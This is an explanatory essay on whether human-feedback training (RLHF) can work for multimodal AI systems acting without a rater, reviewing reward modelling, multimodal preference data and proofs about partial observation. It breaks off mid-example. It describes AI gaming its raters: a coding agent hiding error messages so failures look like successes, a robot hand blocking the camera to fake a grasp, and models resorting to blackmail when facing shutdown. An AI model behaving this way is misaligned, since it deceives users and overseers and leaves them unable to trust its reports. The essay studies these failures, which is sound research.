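# Can human-feedback training work for advanced AI that learns from many modalities and acts without a human rater?

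## How feedback training works, and the argument that it will not carry over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that earn more reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the right reward, but people can tell a helpful answer from an unhelpful one, or a clean table from a dirty one. RLHF uses their judgements in place of the formula. The method became famous through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still counts it among the core stages of making a language model.

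A chatbot is easy to rate because its behaviour is often a few paragraphs of text that a person can read in a minute. Developers also want general-purpose systems that take in images, sound, video and touch, move machines, and work for hours or days with nobody watching. Researchers disagree about whether training on people's judgements can work for such systems.

### From comparisons to a policy

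Raters are the people who give the judgements. The policy is the part of the system that chooses outputs or actions, and training changes it. The reward model is a second network that links the two by predicting how a rater would score a piece of behaviour.

For a chatbot, training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers have it produce two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best. Two is usual, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which brought the method to language models, used four because a rater who has already read the prompt can compare extra answers with little extra effort. The developers then train the reward model on these choices so that it scores the preferred answers higher than the rejected ones. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the policy produces new answers, the reward model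 scores them so that no person needs to read them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well.

The quantity that the policy maximises has a second term, which penalises drift:

average reward-model score − λ × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The reward model learned from outputs like the starting model's, so its scores are least reliable where the policy has moved farthest. Language models trained without the penalty often end up writing nonsense, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses.

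Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how raters choose. The standard one is

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β(G(a) − G(b)))

Here a and b are two stretches of behaviour, and G is the return, the total reward that each one collects. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the rater's choices track the difference in return. If β is 1, and a has a return of 3 and b a return of 1, the difference is 2 and sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, so the rater picks a in about 88 comparisons out of 100. If the returns are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either one.

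The formula also runs backwards. If raters pick a over b 88 per cent of the time, the returns must differ by about 2. If they pick b over some third behaviour c 73 per cent of the time, those two differ by 1. The three returns could then be 3, 1 and 0, or 103, 101 and 100; the comparisons leave only a shared constant open. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, state the general result, which they credit to Skalse and colleagues' *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022): with unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities fix the return of every possible course of behaviour up to one added constant. The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to every return leaves the best policy where it was. (If nobody knows β, the scale stays open too, which is harmless for the same reason.)

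That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that raters err in the particular way the formula describes. Their errors help, because a rater who never erred would choose a over b every time, whether the gap was tiny or enormous, and the comparisons would show the order of the options but not how far apart they are. Those distances matter when a policy has to choose under uncertainty, because without them we can't tell whether a certain b is better than an even chance of a or c. The second assumption is that raters see everything that happened. A rater who sees only part of it compares beliefs about what happened, and Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited data can then favour the wrong policy.

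Real raters do not fit the formula exactly. Casper and colleagues give an example in which this mismatch leads the reward model to rank the worse of two actions higher. The rater always recognises that action A is worth 1. Action B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise values B at 0. Most comparisons therefore favour A, and the reward model ranks A higher, even though the rater's valuations of B average 4.

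### Robots and Atari came first

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the modern form of RLHF on simulated robots and seven Atari video games, before it was applied to text. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked which was better, that the two were equal, or that they could not tell. Meanwhile, the agent kept practising and the reward model kept learning from new comparisons. The team assumed that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

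On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. With human feedback, the agent never beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than an agent trained on the real score, because the raters gave credit for progress towards passing a car, which the score did not. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 judgements. The judgements took less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 hours in simulation.

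People therefore rated very little of what these agents did. Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1 per cent in the abstract in the conference proceedings, and at less than 1 per cent in another version of it. As a rough check, the 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips in the Atari settings cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55 per cent. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one game took about $36 of labour and $25 of computing. Rating every step at that pace would have cost around $7,000.

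In this sense, RLHF has always trained agents mostly without a rater present. A person looks at one moment in several hundred, and the reward model fills in the rest of the time. But the 2017 agents did have a rater who returned repeatedly, and a contractor could understand their tasks after a few sentences of instruction and, for Atari, five minutes of play.

### Four ways to lack a rater

Describing advanced systems as acting "without a rater" conflates four situations, and a fix for one may not help with another. The rater can be absent, so that nobody gives feedback at that time or place, even though a person who was there could have judged the behaviour well. The rater can see only part of what happened and have to guess the rest. The rater can see all of it but be unable to judge it because the work is beyond their understanding. Finally, raters can be too slow or too few, so that their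 feedback arrives after the decision or covers only a small part of what the system did.

A household robot that tidies the kitchen while the family is out has no rater present, but the task is ordinary, and anyone who came home early could judge whether the robot was doing it well. A video would let a rater watch, but it would not show how hard the gripper squeezes a glass. Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with standard robot tasks that penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. They deleted the penalty because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Speed is also a problem, because the team's contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison, which is too long when a robot is about to drop a pan.

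A coding agent that runs overnight also works without a rater present. A reviewer can check its files and logs in the morning, but may still misjudge the work. The log may run to thousands of lines, too many for one reviewer to read. It may also be incomplete. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs software and redirects its error messages so that the user never sees them, which makes a failed installation look like a successful one. A longer log would give the reviewer even more to read. Even when the reviewer does read the code, it may contain a security hole that they don't recognize.

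When a system proposes a new drug, the rater is present and can see the molecule and the full written case for it, but even a specialist cannot tell from these whether the drug will work in patients. The trials that would settle the question take years, so their results come far too late to guide the training. Cameras, logs and more raters of the same ability do not help.

The risk of letting a system act unrated also depends on whether it is still learning. A frozen system, whose parameters are fixed after training, may have learned behaviour that does not suit a new situation. Because that behaviour is no longer being changed by training, developers can sample it afterwards, collect fresh comparisons and train a corrected version. A system that keeps learning unrated is riskier, because its policy is still being optimised against a reward model that nobody is updating, and it may move towards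 behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues tested something close to this. In one variant, a program with access to the true reward stood in for the human rater. They gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, then let the agent keep learning from a reward model that received no new ones. The agent did poorly. In the game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, so they played the same rally over and over. The team concluded that feedback has to arrive throughout the learning, though not at a constant rate. In the successful Atari runs, they reduced the rate of comparisons to roughly an eleventh of its initial level after 50 million steps, according to the schedule they give. This evidence comes from small networks that started from random play, so it shows a danger for systems that learn alone but doesn't show how large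 the danger is for a modern pretrained model.

### The argument

The doubt about RLHF can now take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Feedback conveys only what raters' judgements contain.
2. Advanced systems will use signals that raters do not perceive or cannot judge.
3. These systems will act, and some will go on learning, where no rater is present.
4. What a system learned from rated cases does not reliably extend to unrated ones.
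5. No substitute for the rater conveys the same information.

Therefore feedback training will not suffice alone.

Premise 1 is close to a truism. The contractors in 2017 were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, so they could not pass on anything outside it to the reward model. But the premise is weaker than it sounds, because a judgement may contain more information than the official score, as in Enduro, and because a policy has other sources of knowledge. A language model has trained on a great deal of text about what people value before any rater sees its output, so a few thousand comparisons may only have to point to what it has already learned.

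Premise 2 predicts that raters will see only part of what the AI does and will find some of its work too hard to judge. Premise 3 predicts that raters will be absent, which covers the shortage of raters too, since a person with a million decisions to review will miss nearly all of them. Neither prediction alone shows that feedback training will fail. More than 99 per cent of what the Atari agents did went unrated, yet most of them learned to play because the reward model extended a few judgements to many similar moments.

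So the argument depends mainly on premise 4. If lessons from rated cases extended reliably, a robot could work in a kitchen with no rater present, and an unaided rater's blind spots would matter less. But "extend" can mean that a robot copes with a different kitchen, or that a chemistry system finds correct answers no rater could have recognised. Evidence that a system can do the first is only weak evidence that it can do the second.

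Whether the argument needs premise 5 depends on what counts as feedback training. An AI model might help the rater find mistakes, or give the verdict itself based on written principles. The argument needs premise 5 only if this counts as a better form of feedback training. Otherwise, the first four premises are enough to show that feedback from people needs help. Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists comes from this difference in definition rather than a disagreement about facts.

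### Who holds what

OpenAI accepted the conclusion early, while RLHF was its main tool. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that they did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), that is, to make a system with broadly human-level ability or more act as people intend. Their reason was premise 2. RLHF assumes that people can evaluate the work accurately, and they expected this to fail for tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase. They still called RLHF a core building block, and planned to train models to assist the human evaluators. They also conceded that the hardest part of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal, though a good signal would be necessary either way.

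Casper and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better practice within RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which require a different method. Of the four ways of lacking a rater, they class partial observation by the rater as tractable, which seems optimistic given the later proofs of Lang and colleagues. They class tasks too hard to judge as fundamental, and cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. A shortage of raters involves both classes, since careless mistakes are tractable but the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback is fundamental. They have no separate category for the complete absence of a rater, and the closest problem they list, also fundamental, is that a policy can behave badly after release even if every reward in training was correct. They acknowledge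 that the line between the two classes is not sharp, and they recommend keeping RLHF and adding other safeguards that fail in different ways.

Practice has moved some way in that direction. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of his textbook, describes RLHF as one part of the training that follows the initial language model, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. He too writes that it cannot solve every problem alone, but his reason is more practical. The reward model is only a proxy, so the method needs a strong starting model and tight control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes amplified oversight and robust training the first line of defence against misaligned systems. The second line, monitoring and access control, is there in case the model is misaligned anyway.

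The optimists of 2026 do not defend plain RLHF either, and Leike's own shift shows how their position has changed. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described experiments in which a small model labelled examples for a larger one. The larger model outperformed the small model on a range of language tasks, but barely did so on reward modelling, the task that matters for RLHF. He took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale once raters are weaker than the model they rate. He added that people differ from small models, so the inference rests on an analogy.

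By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, was more hopeful than he had ever been. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that simple interventions, which combined example data, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, cut one class of misbehaviour to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That class included blackmail by models facing shutdown. His evidence of broader progress comes from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. He calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. He also says that all of this happened while people could still understand what the models produced. Supervising work beyond human understanding remains unsolved, he says, and his team made little headway in 2025 on hard tasks without clear-cut answers. Barak's *The state of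 AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the stakes.

Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, starts from much the same facts but is more worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he grants that most current models are pretty well aligned. He argues that developers can check a transcript, see what went wrong and train it away, but that this stops working when the transcript is too complex to check. Developers then need models that behave well for the right reasons, because only those will behave well where nobody can check (premise 4).

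Leike and Hubinger disagree more about how much time the easy period gives researchers than about RLHF. Leike plans to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one while people can still follow the work, and to give it the problem of aligning anything smarter. Hubinger supports the plan but does not want to rely on it, because that researcher must itself be trustworthy and the hard cases may arrive before it is ready.

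## Feedback on images, sound and video

Raters can perceive and judge most of what current systems take in besides text, because people see and hear very well. Premise 2 is the prediction that advanced systems will use signals that raters do not perceive or cannot judge. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than forty recent models by the kinds of input they accept and output they produce. The list covers text, images, audio and video, and no model on it produces all four. It has no column for force, touch or radio.

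But perceiving a signal differs from judging it, and a rater's job varies greatly between a photograph, an hour of sound and an instrument's readings.

### What a comparison conveys

Suppose a rater compares two captions for a photograph of a bus and two cyclists. One caption describes three cyclists, and the other gets the count right but adds a dog that is not there. The rater can spot both errors in seconds by checking the picture. But the choice records only which caption was better overall, so the reward model has to infer what was wrong with each from many other comparisons. This matters less when people compare generated pictures for their looks, because developers want a judgment of the overall impression. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two reward models of this kind, ImageReward and Human Preference Score, whose aesthetic scores guide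 text-to-image systems.

Suppose raters compare two summaries of an hour-long meeting recording, one of which leaves out a decision made in the forty-seventh minute. A rater who listens to the full hour can notice the omission and choose the other summary, but one who skips through the recording will probably choose whichever summary reads better. Both raters produce the same kind of label, so the reward model learns from a mixture of judgements about accuracy and judgements about prose, with no indication of which labels are which.

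Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. People can't sense these pulses, so a rater comparing how two driving systems interpreted the same scan has to rely on software that draws the reflections as dots on a screen. Suppose the software leaves out the weakest reflections, including those from a pedestrian in dark clothes. If only one system marks the pedestrian, the rater sees a mark on an empty stretch of road, takes it for a false alarm, and prefers the system that missed the pedestrian.

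The formula for raters' choices shows why more raters would not help. Let D(a) be what the display shows of behaviour a, and let U be the value that a rater puts on it. Then

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β(U(D(a)) − U(D(b))))

Raters are equally likely to prefer either of two behaviours that look identical on screen, however much the behaviours really differ. Adding raters would measure this probability more precisely but wouldn't reveal the difference. When the display misleads raters, as with the pedestrian, adding more of them makes the reward model more certain of the wrong answer.

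A good display can let raters judge signals they cannot sense. Nobody can sense X-rays, but radiologists judge X-ray images well because the images keep many of the differences that matter for diagnosis. Raters can also often see the effects of a hidden signal. They will notice if a gripper squeezes a glass hard enough to break it, but not if the glass nearly breaks.

### How a reward model takes in a picture

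A multimodal reward model usually starts as a vision-language model. An encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small connecting layer maps these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes picture and text together. To turn such a model into a scorer, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, removed the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, r. Training minimises

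loss = −log sigmoid(r(picture, question, chosen answer) − r(picture, question, rejected answer))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. This is the same method as for text, with a picture added to the input, but the formula doesn't require the score to depend on the picture.

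Newer reward models often write out their reasoning before they choose between two answers. Developers can train these models by reinforcement learning too. In *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the model earns one point when its choice matches the rater's and another when its output follows the required format.

### The price of a label

Preference data for pictures are scarce. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 10,000 human-labelled examples in the LLaVA-RLHF dataset and 16,000 in M-HalDetect, whose annotators marked errors clause by clause. Wang and colleagues used a text collection with about a million labelled examples. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) attribute the difference to the work of labelling, since a rater has to check how the text and the picture fit together as well as judge the writing.

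The largest human-labelled dataset in the survey's list is MM-RLHF, with 120,000 comparisons. To build it, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (*MM-RLHF*, 2025) picked about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million, collected answers from several strong models, and employed more than 50 annotators for two months. The annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics, then ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. They wrote a correct answer if all the answers were equally bad, and added deliberate mistakes to one if all were equally good, to create a contrast.

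Annotators took more than eight minutes on average for each picture question that called for a long answer. The contractors who compared robot clips in 2017 needed three to five seconds, but they only had to make a choice. At eight minutes each, the 9,575 long picture questions come to nearly 1,300 hours of work. If each of the set's 4,235 video questions were about a different hour-long recording, watching them all once would take more than three times as long, before anyone judged an answer.

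The feedback changed some abilities much more than others. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its win rate against other models in WildVision, a test of open-ended conversation about pictures, rose from 15.2 to 37.2 per cent, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.2 to 13.9 per cent. But its score without captions on Video-MME, a test of video understanding, barely changed, from 58.29 to 58.33 per cent, and it did slightly worse on high-resolution pictures. The team attributes the weak result on high-resolution pictures to having few of them in the training data. Another likely reason is that the vision encoder stayed frozen, so the feedback could change how the rest of the model used the encoder's output but not the output itself.

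Their reward model writes a critique before it gives a score. They tested it on 170 pairs, counting an item as correct only if the model ordered every pair of answers correctly. A reward model trained only on comparisons scored about 50 per cent. Training on the annotators' written reasons, which GPT-4o had expanded into fuller critiques, added 17 points. When the team gave the model the annotators' critiques at test time, it scored about 90 per cent. Most of the remaining errors therefore seem to arise when the model works out what is wrong with an answer, although a human critique may also reveal which answer the annotator preferred.

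### Pointing to the mistake

Raters can find it hard to agree on long descriptions. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *RLHF-V* that annotators usually cannot settle on an overall ranking when the descriptions have different strengths and flaws. They give an example but no measured rate of agreement, so it's hard to say how much worse the problem is than for text.

RLHF-V describes the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as the sum of three parts: the behaviour people want, superficial habits that accompany it, and random variation in wording. An overall ranking mixes all three, so annotators corrected answers instead of ranking them. For 1,400 prompts, they rewrote the parts of an answer that did not match the picture. The answers averaged 64 words and needed between two and three corrections each. Wrong or invented objects made up 41 per cent of the errors, positions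 20 per cent and numbers 16.5 per cent.

Each original and its corrected version then formed a training pair. The team used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected text. Their variant gives corrected words five times the weight of unchanged ones.

The results were good, but the headline figure, a 34.8 per cent cut in hallucination (statements that the picture does not support), covers only objects. On 146 test items that people checked, the share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 33.6 to 21.9 per cent. The share with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7 to 55.5 per cent, but about half of that fall may not be due to the corrections, because ordinary training on a human-labelled set of questions about pictures lowered the rate to 65.1 per cent by itself.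 That training did not help with objects, so the corrections account for the improvement there.

Training on corrections also took fewer labels. A model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many overall rankings, though those rankings came from another team's dataset, so the form of the feedback was not the only difference. Correcting is also harder for raters than ranking, because they have to know the right answer and not just which of two answers is better. They can easily correct a count of cyclists, but they can correct a claim about a lidar scan only if the display shows what is really there.

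Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, try to recover the missing reasons for raters' preferences without asking people for them. Two copies of a model discuss which of two answers the rater preferred, and each is rewarded when its verdict matches the label. Training on 39,369 comparisons improved both judging and answering in models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. But the reward depends on the verdicts, so a correct verdict based on a mistaken visual reason gets the same reward as one based on the right reason.

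### Reward models that ignore the picture

Superficial clues remained in RLHF-V, although Yu and colleagues expected corrections to remove them because the two answers in a pair differ only where someone fixed a mistake. Li and colleagues trained reward models on RLHF-V and two other sets of preferences about pictures, both with and without the pictures. On unseen RLHF-V pairs, the model trained and tested without pictures chose the right answer 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.0 per cent for the model with pictures. Across the three datasets, removing the pictures from both training and testing lowered accuracy by an average of 1.2 points.

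The POVID dataset shows how this can happen. Its rejected answers are good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often added irrelevant description. A reward model could therefore do well by marking down such description, without checking the answers against the picture. It scored 100 per cent on unseen POVID pairs but as little as 47.8 per cent on pairs from another source, which is worse than guessing. Answer length explains only part of such results, because the text-only models stayed accurate when the lengths were balanced.

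On average, the reward models with pictures were right 91.4 per cent of the time on data from their own source and 68.1 per cent on data from the other sources. Li and colleagues then divided the unfamiliar data according to whether a text-only model judged each pair correctly. The model with pictures was 39.5 percentage points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. That gap is large, though some gap would be expected because pairs that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Their remedy uses the text-only model during training to find pairs that can't be judged reliably from the text alone, and gives those pairs more weight. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent.

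Developers who test a reward model only on data from the same source as its training data would miss this failure. They can detect it easily by hiding the pictures and checking whether the score falls.

### MSRL: learning to judge from text

Text shortcuts are a reason to doubt that a reward model's judgement carries over from text to images. Wang and colleagues offer the best evidence that it can. They trained reward models of 1, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on text preferences, which are plentiful, before adding images.

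Training began with 40,000 text examples that included written reasons, followed by reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. The parts of the model that process pictures stayed frozen. The next stage used 20,000 preferences about images and videos, with captions by GPT-5 in place of the images and videos. The model received a small extra reward for recognising the type of task, and training continued to include some of the earlier text examples so that the model would not forget them.

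To move from captions to pictures, the team had the caption-trained model judge each example several times. They kept the majority verdict and, from the well-formed explanations that supported it, the one the model was most confident in. They then trained the model to produce both the caption and that explanation from the picture alone. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on another 20,000 examples with their images and videos.

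The 8-billion-parameter model did better on every reported test than a similar model trained only on the multimodal preferences. Accuracy rose from 66.6 to 75.9 per cent on VL-RewardBench and from 76.2 to 80.5 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, two tests of judging answers about pictures. It rose from 70.2 to 75.7 per cent for generated images and from 80.6 to 85.5 per cent for answers about videos. The gains on two tests of generated video were 13.1 and 1.9 points. All four model sizes improved on VL-RewardBench, and 5,000 examples in the last stage were enough for a substantial gain.

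Leaving out the text stage reduced accuracy on VL-RewardBench the most, from 75.9 to 68.8 per cent. Without the last stage, the model still reached 72.6 per cent. To a large extent, the model judged pictures using what it had learned from text about weighing evidence, but the evidence itself came from other sources. Even without the last stage, the model had learned from captions that GPT-5 wrote after seeing the pictures, and from raters' preferences about the original images and videos. It also started with a pretrained vision encoder.

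The gains did not follow a clear pattern, either. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose by 18.2 points on general questions but only 3.7 on hallucination. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.8 points on general questions and 15.1 on hallucination.

This matters for premise 2 because the method needs a system that can already describe the new signal in words. GPT-5 can describe a photograph, but someone would first have to build a system that reliably describes the forces in a robot's wrist. People could check those descriptions only against a display of the forces or against what happened next.

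### How far to trust the scores

Both benchmarks count how often a judge picks the preferred answer from a pair, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues report these averages:

| Judge | VL-RewardBench (%) | Multimodal RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.4 | 91.1 |
| MM-RLHF reward model, 7B | 51.0 | 72.2 |
| Score-only reward model, 8B | 64.3 | 74.9 |
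| Reasoning reward model, 8B | 66.6 | 76.2 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.9 | 80.5 |

(B stands for billions of parameters. The last three rows used the same multimodal preference data.)

Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, does very well on Multimodal RewardBench but scores only 54.6 per cent on the general questions in VL-RewardBench. MSRL scores 75.4 per cent on the same questions. Gemini scores 86.7 per cent on the reasoning questions, so trouble interpreting images probably doesn't explain its low score on the general ones. Unless the labels for the general questions are unreliable, predicting which answer people will like seems to be a separate skill that preference data can teach.

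A reward model with a high benchmark score may not be useful. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built reward models without preference labels. Two of them, trained on different halves of the same data, scored about the same on a benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucination. When the team used its reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, benchmark rank did not predict which models would choose well. Another reward model, trained on the answering model's own mistakes, reduced hallucination in captions by 5.1 points on a standard measure while scoring lower on every reward benchmark.

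Li and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges' VL-RewardBench scores had a correlation above 0.9 with their usefulness. Those judges wrote out their reasoning, and their usefulness was tested on exam-style questions. The benchmarks may therefore be a better guide for that kind of judge than for models that output only a number.

Sound is covered only as part of a wider benchmark, *Omni-Reward* (2025), which tests judges on nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D models. Each item comes with a written criterion, such as a user's particular preference, and the judge must pick the answer that meets it better. A harder version allows ties. Stating what "better" means removes some of the ambiguity that troubled the annotators of long image descriptions. But a benchmark for judges cannot show whether training on their judgements would produce a system that handles sound well.

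### A new problem or a dearer one?

The case that multimodal feedback poses a new problem rests on signals like lidar and force. Developers can pay raters to watch a long video carefully, but no rater can sense radio waves. Reward models can also rely on shortcuts in text, which lets them look accurate while ignoring an entire modality. As systems take in more kinds of signal, reward models will be able to ignore more of them without anyone noticing.

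However, text already produces each of these difficulties. A reviewer has the same problem with thousands of lines of log as with an hour of audio. Reward models for text also favour long answers. A coding agent that hides its error messages leaves its rater as poorly informed as the lidar display does, even though the rater can read every word on the screen.

For pictures, sound and video, the second case is stronger. Raters perceive what they need to, corrections and written reasons make their feedback more informative, and MSRL shows that cheaper labels can replace some of the expensive ones. Lidar and force do pose a problem in principle, because the rater sees only part of what happened, but the problem depends on what the display leaves out. Premise 2 is therefore weaker than the word "multimodal" suggests, because adding a modality makes feedback fail only where neither a display nor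 the visible outcome preserves the differences that matter. None of the experiments described here used lidar, force or radio, so for those signals this conclusion rests only on reasoning.

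## Raters who see only part of what the system did

In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human feedback, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball while raters watched on video. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the ball, and raters sometimes mistook this for a grasp and gave it positive feedback, as Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene as visual cues.

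The raters were present throughout, and anyone can tell whether a hand is holding a ball. But a flat picture shows depth badly, so they had to guess. This was a problem of partial observation, which a second camera would have solved. Partial observation can be worse than having no rater at all, because training acts on the mistaken feedback.

The lidar display that left out a pedestrian had a fixed blind spot. The robot hand's movements could change what the camera missed, and training rewarded movements that did so.

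### What training maximises

Lang and colleagues turned this into mathematics. Let s be everything that happened, and let O(s) be the part that the rater observes. From an observation o, the rater forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each course of events that might lie behind it. The rater then values the observation at the average return under that belief:

believed return of o = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over every possible s

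Raters choose between two observations by the usual sigmoid formula, with believed returns in place of true ones.

Ordinary RLHF takes no account of O or B. It works backwards from the choices as if raters had compared what really happened, so it credits the difference in believed return to the real behaviours. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns, up to a constant,

G_obs(s) = believed return of O(s)

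and reinforcement learning maximises the average of G_obs, written J_obs, instead of the average true return J. In other words, it maximises how good the behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, has the same flaw.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0, and a rater who sees the hand over the ball is 90 per cent sure that it has a grip. Hovering and grasping look the same to the rater, so both score 0.9. But real grasps are difficult, and if one attempt in five visibly fails, trying to grasp averages only 0.72, so the hand scores higher by always hovering.

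This can happen even with a careful rater. The rater in the model weighs the evidence sensibly but doesn't know which policy produced it. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J. For example, a rater who knew that the hand always hovers would give the picture no credit. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is even less realistic during training because the policy keeps changing.

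### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater with a partial view can err in two directions, so Lang and colleagues define two errors for each course of events:

overestimation error E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over everything a policy does gives the policy's own errors, Ē⁺ and Ē⁻.

They then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually the one with the highest true return J. A policy shows deceptive inflation if raters overestimate it more than they overestimate the reference and it also scores higher on J_obs. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference but its J is lower. "Deceptive" here means only that the behaviour produces false beliefs and that training rewards it for doing so, without implying intent.

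Overjustification is the less obvious failure, because the rater ends up better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in fifteen minutes and spend the rest of the hour discussing what to do next. If the student instead spends the full hour going through every detail, the adviser understands the work more accurately, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

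Their Theorem 4.5 gives conditions under which RLHF produces these failures. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that raters choose by the belief-based formula, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest J_obs, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the truly best policy.

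The proof is short. For any course of events, one of the two errors is zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ always equals G_obs − G. Averaged over a policy, this becomes

Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J

When we replace the truly best policy with the one that RLHF selects, J_obs goes up and J goes down, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase too, so Ē⁺ must rise or Ē⁻ must fall. A rise in Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in Ē⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

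The theorem describes what a failure looks like, but not how often failures occur or how much harm they do. Raters' partial view does no harm if the best policy also looks best to them. Lang and colleagues construct one case where raters overestimate the selected policy although it is the best one available, and another where they underestimate the selected policy, but it is still not the best. So a rater's mistake about a policy does not by itself show that training went wrong.

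### The hidden installation failure

Lang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that redirects its error messages. The values here are illustrative. An installation succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Success is worth +5, a visible failure −5, and skipping the installation 0. Hiding the log subtracts 1 whether or not the installation works, because the user would rather have the record.

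With plain logging, the rater sees the truth, and the agent's average is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1. If the agent hides its errors, the true average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−6) = 0, so plain logging is better.

The rater sees something else. Successes look alike with or without the trick, so the rater takes every one for an ordinary success worth 5. A silent log could mean a hidden failure, worth −6, or that the agent attempted nothing, worth 0. If the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability p, hiding looks worth

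0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−6p) = 3 − 2.4p

At p = 0.2 this is 2.52, compared with 1 for plain logging. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, and the gap between 2.52 and the true value of 0 is the overestimation error. Hiding errors looks better whenever p is below 5/6, so even raters who are 80 per cent sure it is happening still reward it. They can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt, and even a small chance of no attempt makes a silent log look better than an error message.

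The success rate has no effect on that threshold, because the two policies look different only when the installation fails. It does affect whether the agent should try at all. If only 40 per cent of attempts succeed, the best policy is to skip the installation. But skipping also leaves a silent log, and a suspicious rater penalises it:

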